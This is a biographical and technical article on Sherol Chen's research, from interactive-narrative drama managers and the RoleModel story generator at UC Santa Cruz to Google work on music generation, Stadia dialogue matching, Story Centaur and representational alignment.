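# Sherol Chen: from game AI research at UC Santa Cruz to Google

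## Education and doctoral research on interactive stories, to 2016

Sherol Chen is a computer scientist at Google who works on artificial intelligence (AI) for making stories, music and images. She did doctoral research at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on interactive narrative, meaning stories that change depending on what the player or reader does. At Google she has worked on YouTube search, Google Cloud, the music project Magenta, the Stadia gaming platform and research on large generative models. She also gives talks and organises events on Christian faith and technology.

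Chen's career spans two ways of building AI. In most games of the 2000s, programmers wrote the AI by hand as rules, such as "if the player is carrying the key, the door opens." A machine-learning model works out its own rules or numerical settings from examples. A generative model learns from examples to produce new text, images or music, and a large language model is a generative model of text that has learned from very large collections of writing. Many such models rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, sentences or other items. Similar items have embeddings that are close together. Chen's doctoral systems ran on hand-written rules and automated search, and machine learning was used only to measure one of them.

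### Education

The main source for Chen's early training is the dated project list on her own page, *AI/ML Research & Tech*. It begins with a music box that ran on a Motorola microcontroller in 2002 and MetroGen, a graphics program that generated cities, in 2003. Later entries include a program that computed visibility in computer graphics in 2006, pathfinding for a Segway robot in 2007 and algorithmic music in 2008. Chen also lists herself as a McNair Scholar in 2004 and 2007, under a US federal programme that prepares undergraduates from low-income or under-represented backgrounds for doctoral study.

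The university's copy of Chen's dissertation, *Authorial Leverage: Artificial Intelligence for Narrative and Storytelling* (2021), supports part of this list. In the acknowledgements, Chen thanks the McNair Scholars Program and several University of Delaware groups, including the computer science department, the honours programme and the office for TRiO, the group of federal programmes that includes McNair. This suggests that Chen was an undergraduate at Delaware, though the acknowledgements give no degree or year.

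Michael Mateas chaired the dissertation committee, and Noah Wardrip-Fruin and Warren Sack were the other members. The title page is dated March 2021, but Chen's own list puts "PhD Thesis" under 2016, and O'Reilly Media already credited her with a doctorate in a 2018 conference biography. The dates may mark different stages, such as a finished draft and the final filing, and Chen does thank mentors who encouraged her "to finish and submit" the work. She doesn't explain the gap in either the list or the dissertation.

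Chen did the research at the Expressive Intelligence Studio, a Santa Cruz group that works on AI for games and stories. Mateas, co-creator of the interactive drama *Façade*, co-wrote all of Chen's papers discussed below. Anne Sullivan, a fellow doctoral student who later wrote *The Grail Framework* (2012) under Mateas, worked with Chen on the adventure game EMPath. Mark Nelson worked on measuring what such a game's software offers its author. Adam Smith worked with Chen on the story generator RoleModel in 2010, and Arnav Jhala and Wardrip-Fruin worked on both RoleModel and its 2012 sequel.

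Chen lists a 2013 position teaching robotics and AI to pre-college students at Stanford. Her Google Research profile also lists teaching in Kazakhstan, China, India, Chile and Peru, without dates or host institutions.

### Drama management and EMPath

Designers who want a game to tell a story must trade the coherence of a linear plot against the choices an open world gives the player. A drama manager is software that tracks a player's progress and steers events toward the kind of story the author wants. According to *Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead* (Nelson and Mateas, 2005), Joseph Bates proposed doing this by search in 1992 and Peter Weyhrauch developed the method in 1997. Earlier research on this approach had used abstract models of games. *Integrating Drama Management into an Adventure Game* (Sullivan, Chen and Mateas, 2008) connected the approach to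 a game that people could play.

EMPath takes place in a dungeon of 25 rooms, in the style of the *Zelda* games. The player must escape by a staircase that is too dark to climb and blocked by rubble. A monkey king holds the candle that will light the stairs. A prisoner holds a talisman that will clear the rubble, and a large guard has the key to the prisoner's cell. The player can pursue the candle and the talisman in either order, or switch between them.

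The author of such a game gives the drama manager a list of plot points, which are the events that matter to the story, such as getting the key. Each carries notes on what must come before it. The author also lists the manager's actions. The manager can cause a plot point, hint at it, block it or unblock it. A player model estimates what the player will do next, and an evaluation function gives any complete sequence of plot points a score. The manager then chooses as follows:

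1. The game reports that the player has reached a plot point, for example by finding the note about the prisoner.
2. The manager lists the actions open to it, including doing nothing.
3. For each action, it works through every order in which the remaining plot points could still occur, leaving out impossible ones such as freeing the prisoner before getting the key.
4. The player model assigns a probability to each possible next plot point, typically from its distance on the map.
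5. The evaluation function scores each completed story, and the manager carries the scores back to the present. Where the next move is the player's, it takes the average weighted by probability. Where the next move is its own, it takes the best.
6. The game carries out the action with the highest expected score, and the process starts again at the next plot point.

Computer scientists call this calculation expectimax. Let *s* be the story so far, *a* an action and *p* a possible next plot point. The value of the action is

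Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*p* | *s*, *a*) · V(*s*, *a*, *p*),

with the sum running over all possible *p*. V is the author's score if the story is then complete, and otherwise the highest Q available from that point. To take invented numbers, suppose that hiding a note leads to a story worth 0.8 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0.4 with probability 0.3. Its value is 0.68. If doing nothing is worth 0.6, the manager hides the note.

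The author decides what counts as a good story. In EMPath, the score rose when earlier events gave the player a reason for later ones, and when plot points from the same quest came together. For instance, after the player finds the note about the prisoner, the manager might remove a note about the candle. The score fell when the manager used heavy-handed actions, to keep it from simply pushing the player through the best plot. Sullivan, Chen and Mateas also had to add a feature called story density, which earlier, abstract versions had not needed. It penalised both long wandering between plot points and plot points that came too close together. They estimated the wandering by multiplying the distance in rooms between two plot points by 1.5. They presented further work on the game in March 2009, in *From Abstraction to Reality*.

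The evidence that players benefited is mixed. Sullivan and colleagues reported a positive effect in early tests but gave no figures. In the dissertation, Chen describes an inconclusive test with 100 people, who played with or without the drama manager and did not know which version they had. Players were asked, among other things, whether they had noticed a chain of cause and effect among the events. But they could not tell plot points from other events in the game, such as their own deaths or fights with minor enemies, which the manager did not model. A manager could therefore make many sensible choices that nobody noticed. Chen gives this as the reason for turning from the player's experience to the author's.

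### Authorial leverage

A drama manager that improves a game may still not be worth building if a designer could get the same result with less work by ordinary means. Chen, Nelson and Mateas (2009) addressed this problem in *Evaluating the Authorial Leverage of Drama Management*. They defined authorial leverage as the power a tool gives an author to create a good interactive experience that fits the author's goals, relative to "the tool's authorial complexity" (roughly, the effort involved).

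The paper came out in October 2009 in the proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Digital Entertainment conference, with Chen as one of three authors. Chen's page lists it under the spring symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, with Sullivan as a fourth author. Both entries may be correct, because a preliminary version appeared at the symposium that spring.

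The researchers compared EMPath's drama manager with scripts and triggers, the usual way designers write interactive stories. A trigger is a condition, such as "the player has the flute and has not met the guard", and a script is what the game does when the condition holds. Nobody had written a set of scripts and triggers that behaved like the drama manager, so the researchers had a machine-learning program produce one. They ran the manager with a simulated player through 2,500 stories, producing 22,000 examples of a partial story paired with the action the manager took. From these the program learned a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests of which plot points and actions had already happened, and in what order. Each path down the tree amounts to a trigger, and the action at the end is the script.

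They then compared the scores of stories produced by trees of different sizes with those produced by the manager itself. A tree with 17 nodes did only slightly better than no drama manager. The closest match had 70 nodes, and larger trees did worse because they fitted the particular stories in the training data too closely. One rule in the 70-node tree, leaving out the tests further up, is to block the information about the wax if the player has not heard about the key from the guard before getting it, the manager has not yet blocked either the wax or the information about its use, and someone has given the flute.

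Chen and colleagues concluded that writing such a policy by hand, though possible in principle, would be infeasible even for a small game. This seems too strong, judging by the size of the tree alone. A tree of yes-or-no tests with 70 nodes has about 35 endpoints, and so about 35 rules, which a patient designer could write. A designer might also find a shorter set of rules than the learning program did, but the researchers did not ask any designers to try.

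Their next test, of how easily an author could change the game, gives better support. They built two larger versions of EMPath. The smallest version had 10 plot points, 33 manager actions (including doing nothing) and 25 rooms, and the largest had 18 plot points, 62 actions and 64 rooms. The best-fitting tree grew so much from the smallest version to the largest that they estimated the change would take hundreds of edits. With the drama manager, an author had to describe 8 new plot points and 29 new actions and enlarge the map. These descriptions are short. For the plot point of getting a sword, the author gives its quest, the two earlier events that should motivate it and its place on the map. For the action in which a character hands the player the sword, the author names the plot point it causes and rates how manipulative it will feel, here 0.9 out of 1. They inferred the number of edits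 from the size of the trees instead of counting them, and acknowledged that tree size was a first approximation.

Finally, they checked that the manager was not forcing every player through the same few plots. Across 50,000 simulated runs, the tree that best matched the manager still produced more than 6,000 different sequences of plot points. The smallest tree produced more than 14,000, but small trees had given worse stories, so the manager's policy gave up some variety for quality.

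All these results come from one game and a simulated player, and quality was measured by the game's own evaluation function. The learned trees also made illegal moves. Some tried to cause events that had already happened, and some blocked an essential plot point without ever unblocking it. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a designer writing scripts would have to handle these cases too, so scripting would take more work than the trees suggest. They made a reasonable case that a drama manager saves effort as a game grows, but did not measure how much effort either method takes a human author.

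In the dissertation Chen widened the idea into a formula:

authorial leverage = (quality × variations × control) / effort

Variations are the meaningfully different experiences a system can offer, and control is how freely the author can change or extend the story without breaking it. Chen presents the formula as conceptual, and its terms have no units, so it works better as a checklist than as a calculation. A linear story rates high on quality and control and takes little effort, but offers little variation. A branching story offers variation but takes a lot of effort. The term "authorial leverage" remained in use after the project. Garbe, a later Santa Cruz student, wrote a dissertation around it, *Increasing Authorial Leverage in Generative Narrative Systems* (2020), and Chen applied it to large language models in 2023.

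### RoleModel

An author using a drama manager must describe every event it arranges. Chen's next system, presented in *RoleModel* (Chen, Smith and colleagues, 2010), was a story generator that works from the characters' dramatic roles and lets the author leave much of the story unspecified.

The author writes a short file that names the characters, sets the number of time steps and lists the roles and actions the story must or must not contain. The file can specify very little, fix a few points or lay down a complete plot for the system to vary. A solver program combines the file with general rules about the story world and searches for a set of events that satisfies them all. In this method, called abductive logic programming, the solver starts from what must be true at the end and finds events that would explain it. Other rules keep track of time, so that a character who receives a sword,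 for instance, still has it until some event takes it away.

Characters who cause harm become aggressors and those who suffer it become victims, with some exceptions. A character who kills in self-defence, by accident or because someone else manipulated them is not an aggressor, and one who wanted or provoked the harm is not a victim. Chen took these exceptions partly from the psychologist Robert Abelson, who in the 1960s tried to model how people explain away facts that threaten their beliefs. Another influence was Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which several characters give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

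Chen's dissertation includes a small example with three characters, Alice, Bob and Eve, and four time steps. The story's author requires that Bob kill Alice, that Alice comfort Bob, and that Eve be an aggressor while Alice and Bob are not. This looks contradictory, since Bob must commit a murder without being an aggressor. In the solver's story, Eve tricks Bob, Bob ties up Alice, Alice comforts Bob, and Bob kills Alice. The trick shifts the blame to Eve. The solver also made both Alice and Bob victims, which the author had neither asked for nor ruled out. A few lines of input can settle much of a story, but the output is a bare list of events with no prose and little motive.

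Chen, Deunsing and colleagues (2012) added a visual display of these logical stories in *RoleModelVis*, which they demonstrated at the conference series that had published the 2009 paper. They also turned from generating stories to responding to a player. They wanted the player's choices to change the supplementary parts of a story while its core stayed as the author intended. Chen illustrates the distinction in the dissertation with Little Red Riding Hood, who could bring her grandmother a turkey sandwich or a peanut butter one without meaningfully changing the story.

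The dissertation also tests RoleModel with readers. In *Robot Detective*, an online picture story, RoleModel supplied captions for five fixed drawings that show two brothers (Al and Parry), a third character called Eliza, and a killing. In one version, the system had to make Eliza an aggressor, and in the captions she talked Al into attacking Parry, who killed Al in self-defence. In the other, it had to make her a victim, and Parry picked a fight with her and later killed Al without meaning to. All 25 readers of the first version called Eliza an aggressor, compared with none of the 23 readers of the second. One of the 25 called her a victim, compared with 16 of the 23.

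Readers could therefore interpret a character in two different ways from the same drawings, without extra artwork. But some of the difference came directly from the captions, one of which states that Eliza had manipulated Al. Readers also had trouble deciding whether Al and Parry were aggressors, although the system had set both not to be. Chen treats this as outside the study's focus, but it bears on the excuses central to RoleModel, because Parry's self-defence and his accident were meant to clear him. The test did not cover how highly readers rated the stories or how long an author would need to write the rules behind them.

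## YouTube, Cloud, music generation and Stadia: work at Google to 2021

Chen was very probably working at Google before she finished her doctorate. In May 2015 Google filed a patent application that names her as one of four inventors, and her own list dates her thesis to 2016. In July 2023 Foster wrote in *APU Hosts "Human Flourishing in the Age of AI" Conference* that Chen had worked for "a big tech company for more than a decade". If that company was Google and she worked there without a break, she had started by mid-2013. Neither Chen's list nor her biographies give a start date.

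In 2018, according to O'Reilly Media, Chen was a developer advocate for machine learning at Google Cloud, the company's computing service for businesses, and also did research for the music project Magenta. By May 2020 she was a software engineer at Stadia, Google's service for streaming video games, according to the guest biography for allthingsnew.tech's *Creative and Created in God's Image* (2020), an episode of a podcast on theology and technology.

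Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so these are weak independent evidence. Chen's research papers confirm the music work, and the patent supports her account of working on YouTube. The evidence for the Cloud job is the biographies and her own list of talks.

### YouTube search

The patent application, Ross, Cheng and colleagues (2016), *Algorithmic Radio for Arbitrary Textual Queries*, covers a way of turning a text search into a playlist. Music services often choose songs from what a listener has played or rejected before. This method relies on the query and on playlists that other people have already made:

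1. The system finds existing playlists that match the query.
2. It gives each playlist a relevance score, which can also reflect how often people play it and how recently someone changed it.
3. For every song or video in those playlists, it combines the relevance scores of all the playlists that contain it.
4. It puts the top-scoring items into a new playlist and offers this among the search results as a "radio station".

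If the system combines the scores by adding them, the score of an item *c* for a query *q* is

S(*c*, *q*) = Σ R(*p*, *q*),

where R is the relevance of a playlist and the sum runs over every matching playlist *p* that contains the item. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search for "songs for a rainy drive" finds three playlists with relevance scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. A song that is only in the first scores 0.9. A song in both of the others scores 1.1 and ranks higher, because two people thought it belonged.

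The patent office granted the patent in April 2020, according to Patent Leaderboard, a site that compiles US patent records. Chen lists it as the "YouTube Patent", and according to her Google Research profile, she "built algorithmic search results for YouTube". The invention fits that description, but the patent does not show whether YouTube used the method or how the four inventors divided the work.

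### Google Cloud and Magenta

A developer advocate explains a company's tools to outside programmers. Chen lists 2017 talks at an O'Reilly conference and at the developer summit for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. She also lists a 2018 talk at the film studio Pixar and keynotes at the Google Cloud Summit in Tel Aviv in 2018 and 2019.

Magenta was a project on music and creativity within Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group. Chen was second among the four authors on a short workshop paper, *Towards Mixed-Initiative Generation of Multi-Channel Sequential Structure* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2018). Mark Nelson, who had worked with her on authorial leverage, was also an author. "Mixed-initiative" means that a person and a program can each take the lead in making decisions. "Multi-channel" refers to material with several coordinated timelines, such as the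 voices in a choral piece.

The paper starts from a weakness in the generative models of the time. Most music models composed from start to finish in a single pass, choosing each note on the basis of the notes before it. In mathematical terms, such a model breaks the probability of a whole piece *x* into a chain:

P(*x*) = P(*x*₁) · P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) · P(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂) · …

A model of this kind can continue a phrase convincingly, but it cannot go back and change the opening to suit the ending. Human composers write fragments out of order and revise earlier choices. Huang, Chen and colleagues wrote that deep generative systems still could not reliably represent the beginnings, middles and ends of long pieces.

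Their case study was Coconet, an existing model that can fill in a score in any order. Cheng-Zhi Anna Huang, Tim Cooijmans, Adam Roberts, Aaron Courville and Douglas Eck introduced it in *Counterpoint by Convolution* (2017). Chen was not one of Coconet's creators, though Huang and Eck were her co-authors in 2018.

Coconet represents a score as a stack of grids, one for each instrument or voice, with time along one side and pitch along the other. Its creators trained a neural network to reconstruct scores from which parts were missing. The trained network can take any set of known notes, *C*, and estimate P(*x*ᵢ | *x*_C), the probability of each possible value at a missing position *i*. To harmonise a melody, for example:

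1. The user enters the melody and leaves the other voices blank.
2. Coconet estimates probabilities for the missing notes and draws notes from them.
3. It erases some of the notes it has just written and fills them in again, with the remaining notes as context.
4. It repeats the erasing and filling, so that an early choice can still change to fit a later one.

This procedure, called blocked Gibbs sampling, is a rough substitute for a composer's rewriting. The same model can write a transition between two passages or rewrite a piece by removing and regenerating one voice at a time.

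A person specifies what they want by supplying notes that Coconet must work around. In the 2018 paper's example, a musician writes a melody, represented by "Ode to Joy", that sets out the beginning, middle and end of a piece. She then wonders what would happen if the last two notes went up instead of down. Coconet writes new lower voices for the altered tune, changing the key as well as individual notes so that the piece still sounds finished. If she wants the ending to be a surprise, she can make the turn more abrupt by limiting how far back Coconet may make changes.

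Huang, Chen and colleagues distinguished surface changes, such as moving two notes, from high-level changes, such as turning a phrase from major to minor. A high-level change usually requires many surface changes, so a tool needs a way to work them out. The designer must also decide which controls to give the user, how those controls affect the generator and how much the user can influence the result.

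In the example, the musician supplies the beginning, middle and end, so the long-term structure comes largely from the person. That may be a sensible division of labour, but one short, famous tune is thin evidence for it, and the paper reports no test with musicians. The paper's stated goal was to extend the approach to stories, and it cites RoleModel as a precedent because that system also completes a partial specification. RoleModel's creators wrote its rules by hand, however, while Coconet learned its patterns from scores.

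Chen also helped study how to bring knowledge of users into this research. Google's People and AI Research group placed user-experience staff, who study what people need from a product and design it accordingly, in a machine-learning research group for three months. The first full-time cohort joined a team building generative models to help people compose music. Kayacik, Chen, Signe Noerly, Jess Holbrook, Roberts and Eck described the arrangement in *Identifying the Intersections* (2019), published in the extended abstracts of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

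They concluded that user-experience staff who join while researchers are still creating a model help them identify the human needs it will meet. They also thought interfaces for creative work are stronger when people with different points of view contribute, and they recommended design processes and ways for the two professions to communicate. These lessons come from a single cohort in one team, so they are better read as practical advice than as a measured effect.

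Later work at Magenta gives some support to the emphasis on user control. Researchers there compared tools for composing music to convey an emotion and found that more expressive models and more steerable interfaces led to more evocative and coherent pieces. Magenta continued after Google Brain became part of Google DeepMind in 2023, and released a live music generator, Magenta RealTime, in 2025.

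### Speaking to characters at Stadia

By 2020 Chen had returned to games. Her podcast biography describes her Stadia job as applied research on "AI-enabled believable characters". Stadia's developers wanted to make games easier to build and were testing an approach they called Semantic ML, which lets people direct a game in ordinary English. 9to5Google (2020) reported that this could let less technical team members contribute without a programmer's help and make characters more realistic. Google had several demonstrations ready, but it was unclear how far development had gone.

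The games trade magazine MCV featured one such prototype, about a fox, by the designer Anna Kipnis. Chen's list includes an "STT (speech-to-text) Fox Demo" for 2020. This was probably a version of Kipnis's prototype that accepted speech, though the entry has no details.

Kipnis also co-wrote *Semantic Chat*, a 2020 workshop paper on which Chen was the first of seven authors. It addresses a problem with communication between players in games. Open voice chat lets players say anything, which is hard to moderate and breaks the illusion of a fictional world. A fixed menu of messages keeps players in character but lets them express very little. In the card game *Hearthstone*, each hero can express only six sentiments.

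Semantic Chat would let players speak freely while their characters say only what a writer has approved. The game transcribes the player's speech, finds the scripted line closest in meaning and has the character speak it. In an early version of the idea, an augmented-reality installation of *Façade*, a hidden person typed what the player said, and the software matched the words to an intent.

Pietrzak, Kipnis and Hoffman-John (2020), in *Text to Dialog*, used the same kind of matching. They relied on the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into an embedding. Suppose that a player whose character is a pirate stops at the mouth of a cave and says, "I'm not going in there, it's too dark." The game compares the embedding of this sentence with those of the pirate's scripted lines. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

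sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Here *u* and *v* are the two embeddings. The top of the fraction multiplies them number by number and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for their lengths. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the player's sentence has the invented embedding (0.6, 0.8), the comparison might look like this:

| Scripted line | Embedding | Similarity |
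|---|---|---|
| "Ye'll not get me down that black hole!" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| "Hand over the gold." | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| "Fair winds to ye, friend." | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 |

The pirate speaks the first line, although it shares almost no words with what the player said. Pietrzak and colleagues called this semantic dialect matching. They also described semantic dialog selection, in which a game uses the player's words to choose between branches of a story. At the cave, the game could use the same sentence to choose "refuse the quest" over "accept the quest".

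The writer keeps control over what characters say but has to write every line. Even the closest matching line may fit poorly, so a designer needs a rule for when the character should stay silent or ask again. Chen and colleagues placed their proposal between a branching book with a few fixed choices and *AI Dungeon*, a game in which a language model generates the story. They presented believable voice characters as an open challenge and reported no test with players.

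Chen's part in *Text to Dialog* is uncertain. Google's page for the paper names only Pietrzak, Kipnis and Erin Hoffman-John, but the paper also appears on Chen's Google Research profile and in her own list. Google's pages can leave authors out; the one for the 2019 user-experience paper credits only Holbrook, one of its six authors.

Google said in *A message about Stadia and our long term streaming strategy* that Stadia had not gained the users the company expected, and it shut the service down on 18 January 2023.

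### Story Centaur

Chen's next published project generated lines instead of matching them. *Story Centaur* (2021) presented a tool that lets writers adapt a large language model to their own purposes without programming. Ben Swanson was the first author, followed by Kory Mathewson, Ben Pietrzak, Chen and Monica Dinculescu.

Story Centaur uses few-shot learning, in which a model is shown a handful of examples to get it to do a new task. Language models of the time mainly continued whatever text they received, so a user had to present the task as a text to continue. The tool organises this into what Swanson and colleagues called a Formula, which consists of pairs of inputs and desired outputs and a template of fixed phrases that surround them.

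A Formula for animal noises might use the template "I saw a … ! It goes … ." The writer enters "cow" and "moo", then "dog" and "woof". The software inserts each pair into the template and adds an end marker. For the new input "duck", it adds "I saw a duck! It goes" and has the model continue the text. If the model produces "quack", a full stop and the end marker, the software extracts "quack" as the answer. If the continuation doesn't follow the template, the software discards it and tries another.

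A writer starts with at least two examples. The model then generates more, and the writer keeps the good ones until there are perhaps ten. A test mode measures how often the model's output follows the template.

Swanson and colleagues built several writing aids in this way:

- **Magic Word** continues a passage with text that must include a word the writer has chosen.
- **Say It Again** rewrites a plain sentence in the voice of a particular character. It could often imitate a famous character, such as Data from *Star Trek*, from examples of other characters' speech alone.
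- **Story Spine** suggests plot points in plain sentences, then rewrites each in more colourful prose that fits the story so far.
- **Character Maker** fills in blank parts of a character description, such as the backstory, from the parts the writer has completed.
- **Improv Prompts** supplies suggestions for improvised theatre, in a tone that follows the examples.

Like Chen's earlier systems, Story Spine separates the events of a story from how it tells them. It was a response to a known weakness of language models at the time, which lost coherence as their text grew longer. The writer could edit the plot points but not the finished prose, because the software had to track which sentence belonged to which event.

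The researchers reported that they could not make a Formula that completed rhyming couplets, which require control of sound and metre as well as meaning. Formulas were also hard to build when an input or output was much longer than a few sentences, and often none of the model's attempts followed the template. Even Magic Word had a surprisingly low success rate after many revisions, though paraphrasing was much easier.

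They judged the results by reading them and left studies with human participants to later work, so the paper does not show that writers wrote better or faster with the tool. The public release did not include a language model, because running one was expensive and needed special hardware. Users had to connect their own model, and the results would reflect any biases it had.

A writer could create and test a Formula in Story Centaur alone, but someone still had to write code to turn it into a finished tool like Magic Word. Today's chatbots have made much of this setup unnecessary, since a writer can describe the task in a sentence.

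## Research on large generative models since 2022

After Story Centaur, Chen's published research shifted from building writing tools to evaluating how well generative models serve their users. According to her Google Research profile in January 2026, she worked in that division, "building and understanding large Machine Learning models". On her own page in December 2025, she called herself an AI Research Engineer working on representational alignment, the degree to which two systems, such as a person and a model, represent the same things in similar ways.

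Neither page names her team or gives a start date for the job. Her papers list her affiliation as Google Research in 2023 and Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, in June 2024. The newest dated entries on her own page are from 2024, and neither page lists a paper from 2025 or 2026, so both may lag behind her current work. Some entries are only a few words long, such as "AutoRating" for 2024. Outside Google, Chen says she chaired the 2022 doctoral consortium of ICIDS, a conference on interactive storytelling, and advised the San Francisco Symphony on an AI-inspired production.

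Chen's first paper of this period, *Understanding Post-Baccalaureate Cultural Gaps* (Chen, Ali et al., 2022), surveyed the barriers that keep people from disadvantaged backgrounds out of machine-learning research. She was the first of nine authors, and the paper appeared at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Chen and her colleagues argued that such students can gain the technical knowledge and still struggle to join graduate programmes and collaborations because they don't know the customs of academic life. Some of the federal TRIO programmes, which included Chen's own McNair scholarship, address these customs directly. Chen and her colleagues suggested that standard procedures could make research culture easier to understand, and they recommended ways to study the problem further.

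### Authorial leverage and language models

Chen, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an Authorial Leverage Evaluation Framework*, applied to language models the idea that Chen had first tested on a drama manager in 2009. Chen was the first of ten authors. The others included Mark Nelson from the 2009 paper, Kory Mathewson from Story Centaur and Carter Morgan, a comedian. They summarised the idea as a ratio:

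authorial leverage = audience experience / authorial effort

The ratio's numerator includes whether the audience has the experience the author intended, and its denominator is the effort or cost of adopting the tool. Chen's dissertation gave a more detailed version of the numerator, multiplying quality, variations and control.

EMPath's author had to describe every plot point before the drama manager could do anything. A language model can write a scene from one sentence, so more of the author's work is steering the model and choosing and correcting its output.

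The paper is a proposal and reports no new experiments. It builds on earlier studies of Wordcraft, an editor in which a writer and a language model work on a story together, and Dramatron, which helps playwrights and screenwriters produce scripts in layers, with the output of one step becoming part of the prompt for the next. Fifteen theatre and film professionals tried Dramatron, and its creators collected comments from actors after public productions of plays written with it. The studies of both tools looked mainly at the author's experience. Chen and colleagues pointed out that research on how audiences view such plays was still lacking, which leaves the numerator of their ratio largely unmeasured.

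They proposed research focused on authors and on audiences. The author-focused research would aim to reduce effort by adapting models to particular tasks and to a writer's preferences. A writer might tell the model in plain language what was wrong with a joke, and the model would adjust. Since retraining is expensive, they suggested methods that choose the most informative examples to learn from. The audience-focused research would study what makes a performance good and for whom. Researchers would collect judgments from people of different backgrounds and keep their disagreements in the data, so that an author could aim at a particular audience.

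Comedy suited both directions because jokes are short, researchers have spent decades labelling and formalising them, and there are strong communities of expert performers. Opinions about what is funny also differ sharply, which makes comedy a hard test for any single measure of quality. Stand-up suited a tool like Dramatron less well than film did, because one comedian may deliver an hour of one-liners and another a single long monologue.

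Chen and colleagues also observed that much popular "AI comedy" was funny because the machine had failed. In the film *Sunspring*, for example, the actors humorously interpreted absurd machine-written stage directions. Laughter could therefore misrepresent a model's skill. They argued that researchers must first decide what role the machine plays, such as writer, talk-show guest or straight man.

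The Dramatron study had identified three risks: biased or offensive text, copyright infringement and harm to creative livelihoods. Chen and colleagues added a fourth, that writers might let the machine do their thinking. Their ratio handles this risk poorly because effort lowers the score, so a tool that did all the thinking could score very highly unless the evaluator also measured how much of the result came from the writer. The paper gives no method for measuring that, or for quantifying either half of the ratio.

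Two of the co-authors, Mathewson and Piotr Mirowski, later worked on a study of the kind the paper called for, *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024). Twenty professional comedians who already used AI attended three-hour workshops, ten of them at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe and ten online. They wrote material with language models, filled in a questionnaire on how well the tool supported their creativity, and discussed it in groups, so the study again covers the author's side of the ratio.

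Chen had a smaller part in a broad review of writing software, *A Design Space for Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants* (Lee, Gero and colleagues, 2024). The team started with 419 candidate papers and selected 115 that involved a specific technology, a human writer and an interface between them. They used these papers and their own expertise to catalogue design choices under five headings: task, user, technology, interaction and ecosystem (which covers matters such as laws and cost). The catalogue has 35 dimensions, each a question about the design, and 143 possible answers. One dimension is how the user steers the system, and the answers include explicit control, implicit control and none.

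Designers can use the catalogue to compare tools or look for combinations nobody has tried. It describes the choices without ranking them, so designers can't use it to determine which tool helps a writer most. Lee and colleagues list Chen 30th of 36 authors in the published version. The preprint lists her among the advisors, who appear alphabetically after the project leads and team members.

### Representational alignment

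*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defined representational alignment as how closely two or more systems, which can be people, animals or machines, match in the way they represent information internally. Two systems can give the same answers while representing information differently. For example, a person and a vision model may both recognise a cat in a photograph, the person mainly by its shape and the model mainly by the texture of its fur.

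The paper's framework is the joint work of 33 authors from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. It was meant to give the three fields a common language, because researchers in each kept rediscovering the others' ideas under different names. Chen is listed in a large middle group in alphabetical order, so her position doesn't show what she contributed.

The framework divides a typical study into five parts. Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents animals and vehicles as a person does:

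1. The **data** are the items shown to both systems, such as the words "dog", "wolf" and "car".
2. The **systems** are the person and the model.
3. The **measurements** are what the researcher can observe: the person's ratings of how different the items are, and the model's internal activity as it processes each word.
4. The **embeddings** are the numbers the researcher derives from those measurements, which in this case are the distances between each pair of items.
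5. The **alignment function** turns the two sets of numbers into one score.

With invented distances for one person and two models, the comparison looks like this:

| Pair | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| dog–car | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| wolf–car | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Rank correlation with the person | – | 1 | 0.5 |

A rank correlation compares the order of the distances and ignores their exact sizes. When there are no ties, the formula is

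ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two lists. Model A puts the pairs in the same order as the person, so every *d* is 0 and the score is 1. Model B swaps the first two. Two of its differences have size 1, the squares add up to 2, and the score is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

Model B places dogs closer to cars than to wolves, yet its score is still positive, because with only three pairs, swapping two neighbouring ranks lowers the score only to 0.5. Real studies use many more items. The score can also be too high. A model with distances of 6, 7 and 9 would score a perfect 1, although it puts dogs almost as far from wolves as from cars.

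Other alignment functions overlook different properties. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the example of two systems that both carry signals A and B. In one, 99% of neurons carry A and 1% carry B, and in the other the proportions are reversed. A method that predicts one system's activity from the other's would rate them as identical because both contain the same information, while a method that compares distances would rate them as very different. The researchers recommended using several measures and checking whether the conclusions hold across them.

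Studies of representational alignment have three separate aims:

- **Measuring** means finding out how well two systems already agree. In a 2008 study, researchers showed the same pictures to monkeys and people, recorded activity in a brain region involved in recognising objects, and found that the two species' distances had a similar structure.
- **Bridging** means translating two systems' representations into a shared space so that researchers can compare or combine them. Neuroscientists do this with brain scans from different people. For model B, a researcher would learn a mapping between its internal numbers and the person's ratings and leave the model itself alone.
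- **Increasing** means changing at least one system to make it more like the other, for instance by retraining model B until dogs and wolves move closer together.

Researchers have tried the third aim on vision models, adjusting them with people's choices of the odd one out among sets of images. The adjusted models became better at learning from a few examples and at spotting anomalies. But in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), this kind of adjustment also made different models more alike. Correlations between their representations were typically 0.2 to 0.5 at first, and the representations became much more similar after researchers fitted each model to human choices about images of 1,854 objects. A close match to people may therefore owe more to the fitting than to the original model.

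Chen uses the term for a more practical goal, writing that she studies representational alignment "for how generative models can better adapt to user intent". The 2023 definition does not cover what a user wants. A model could group animals and vehicles exactly as a person does and still fail to do what that person asks. Conversely, two sorting programs can produce the same ordered list by completely different steps. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that aligned representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned behaviour. But they thought the two were linked closely enough that aligning representations might help align behaviour, which is the most natural way to read Chen's phrase.

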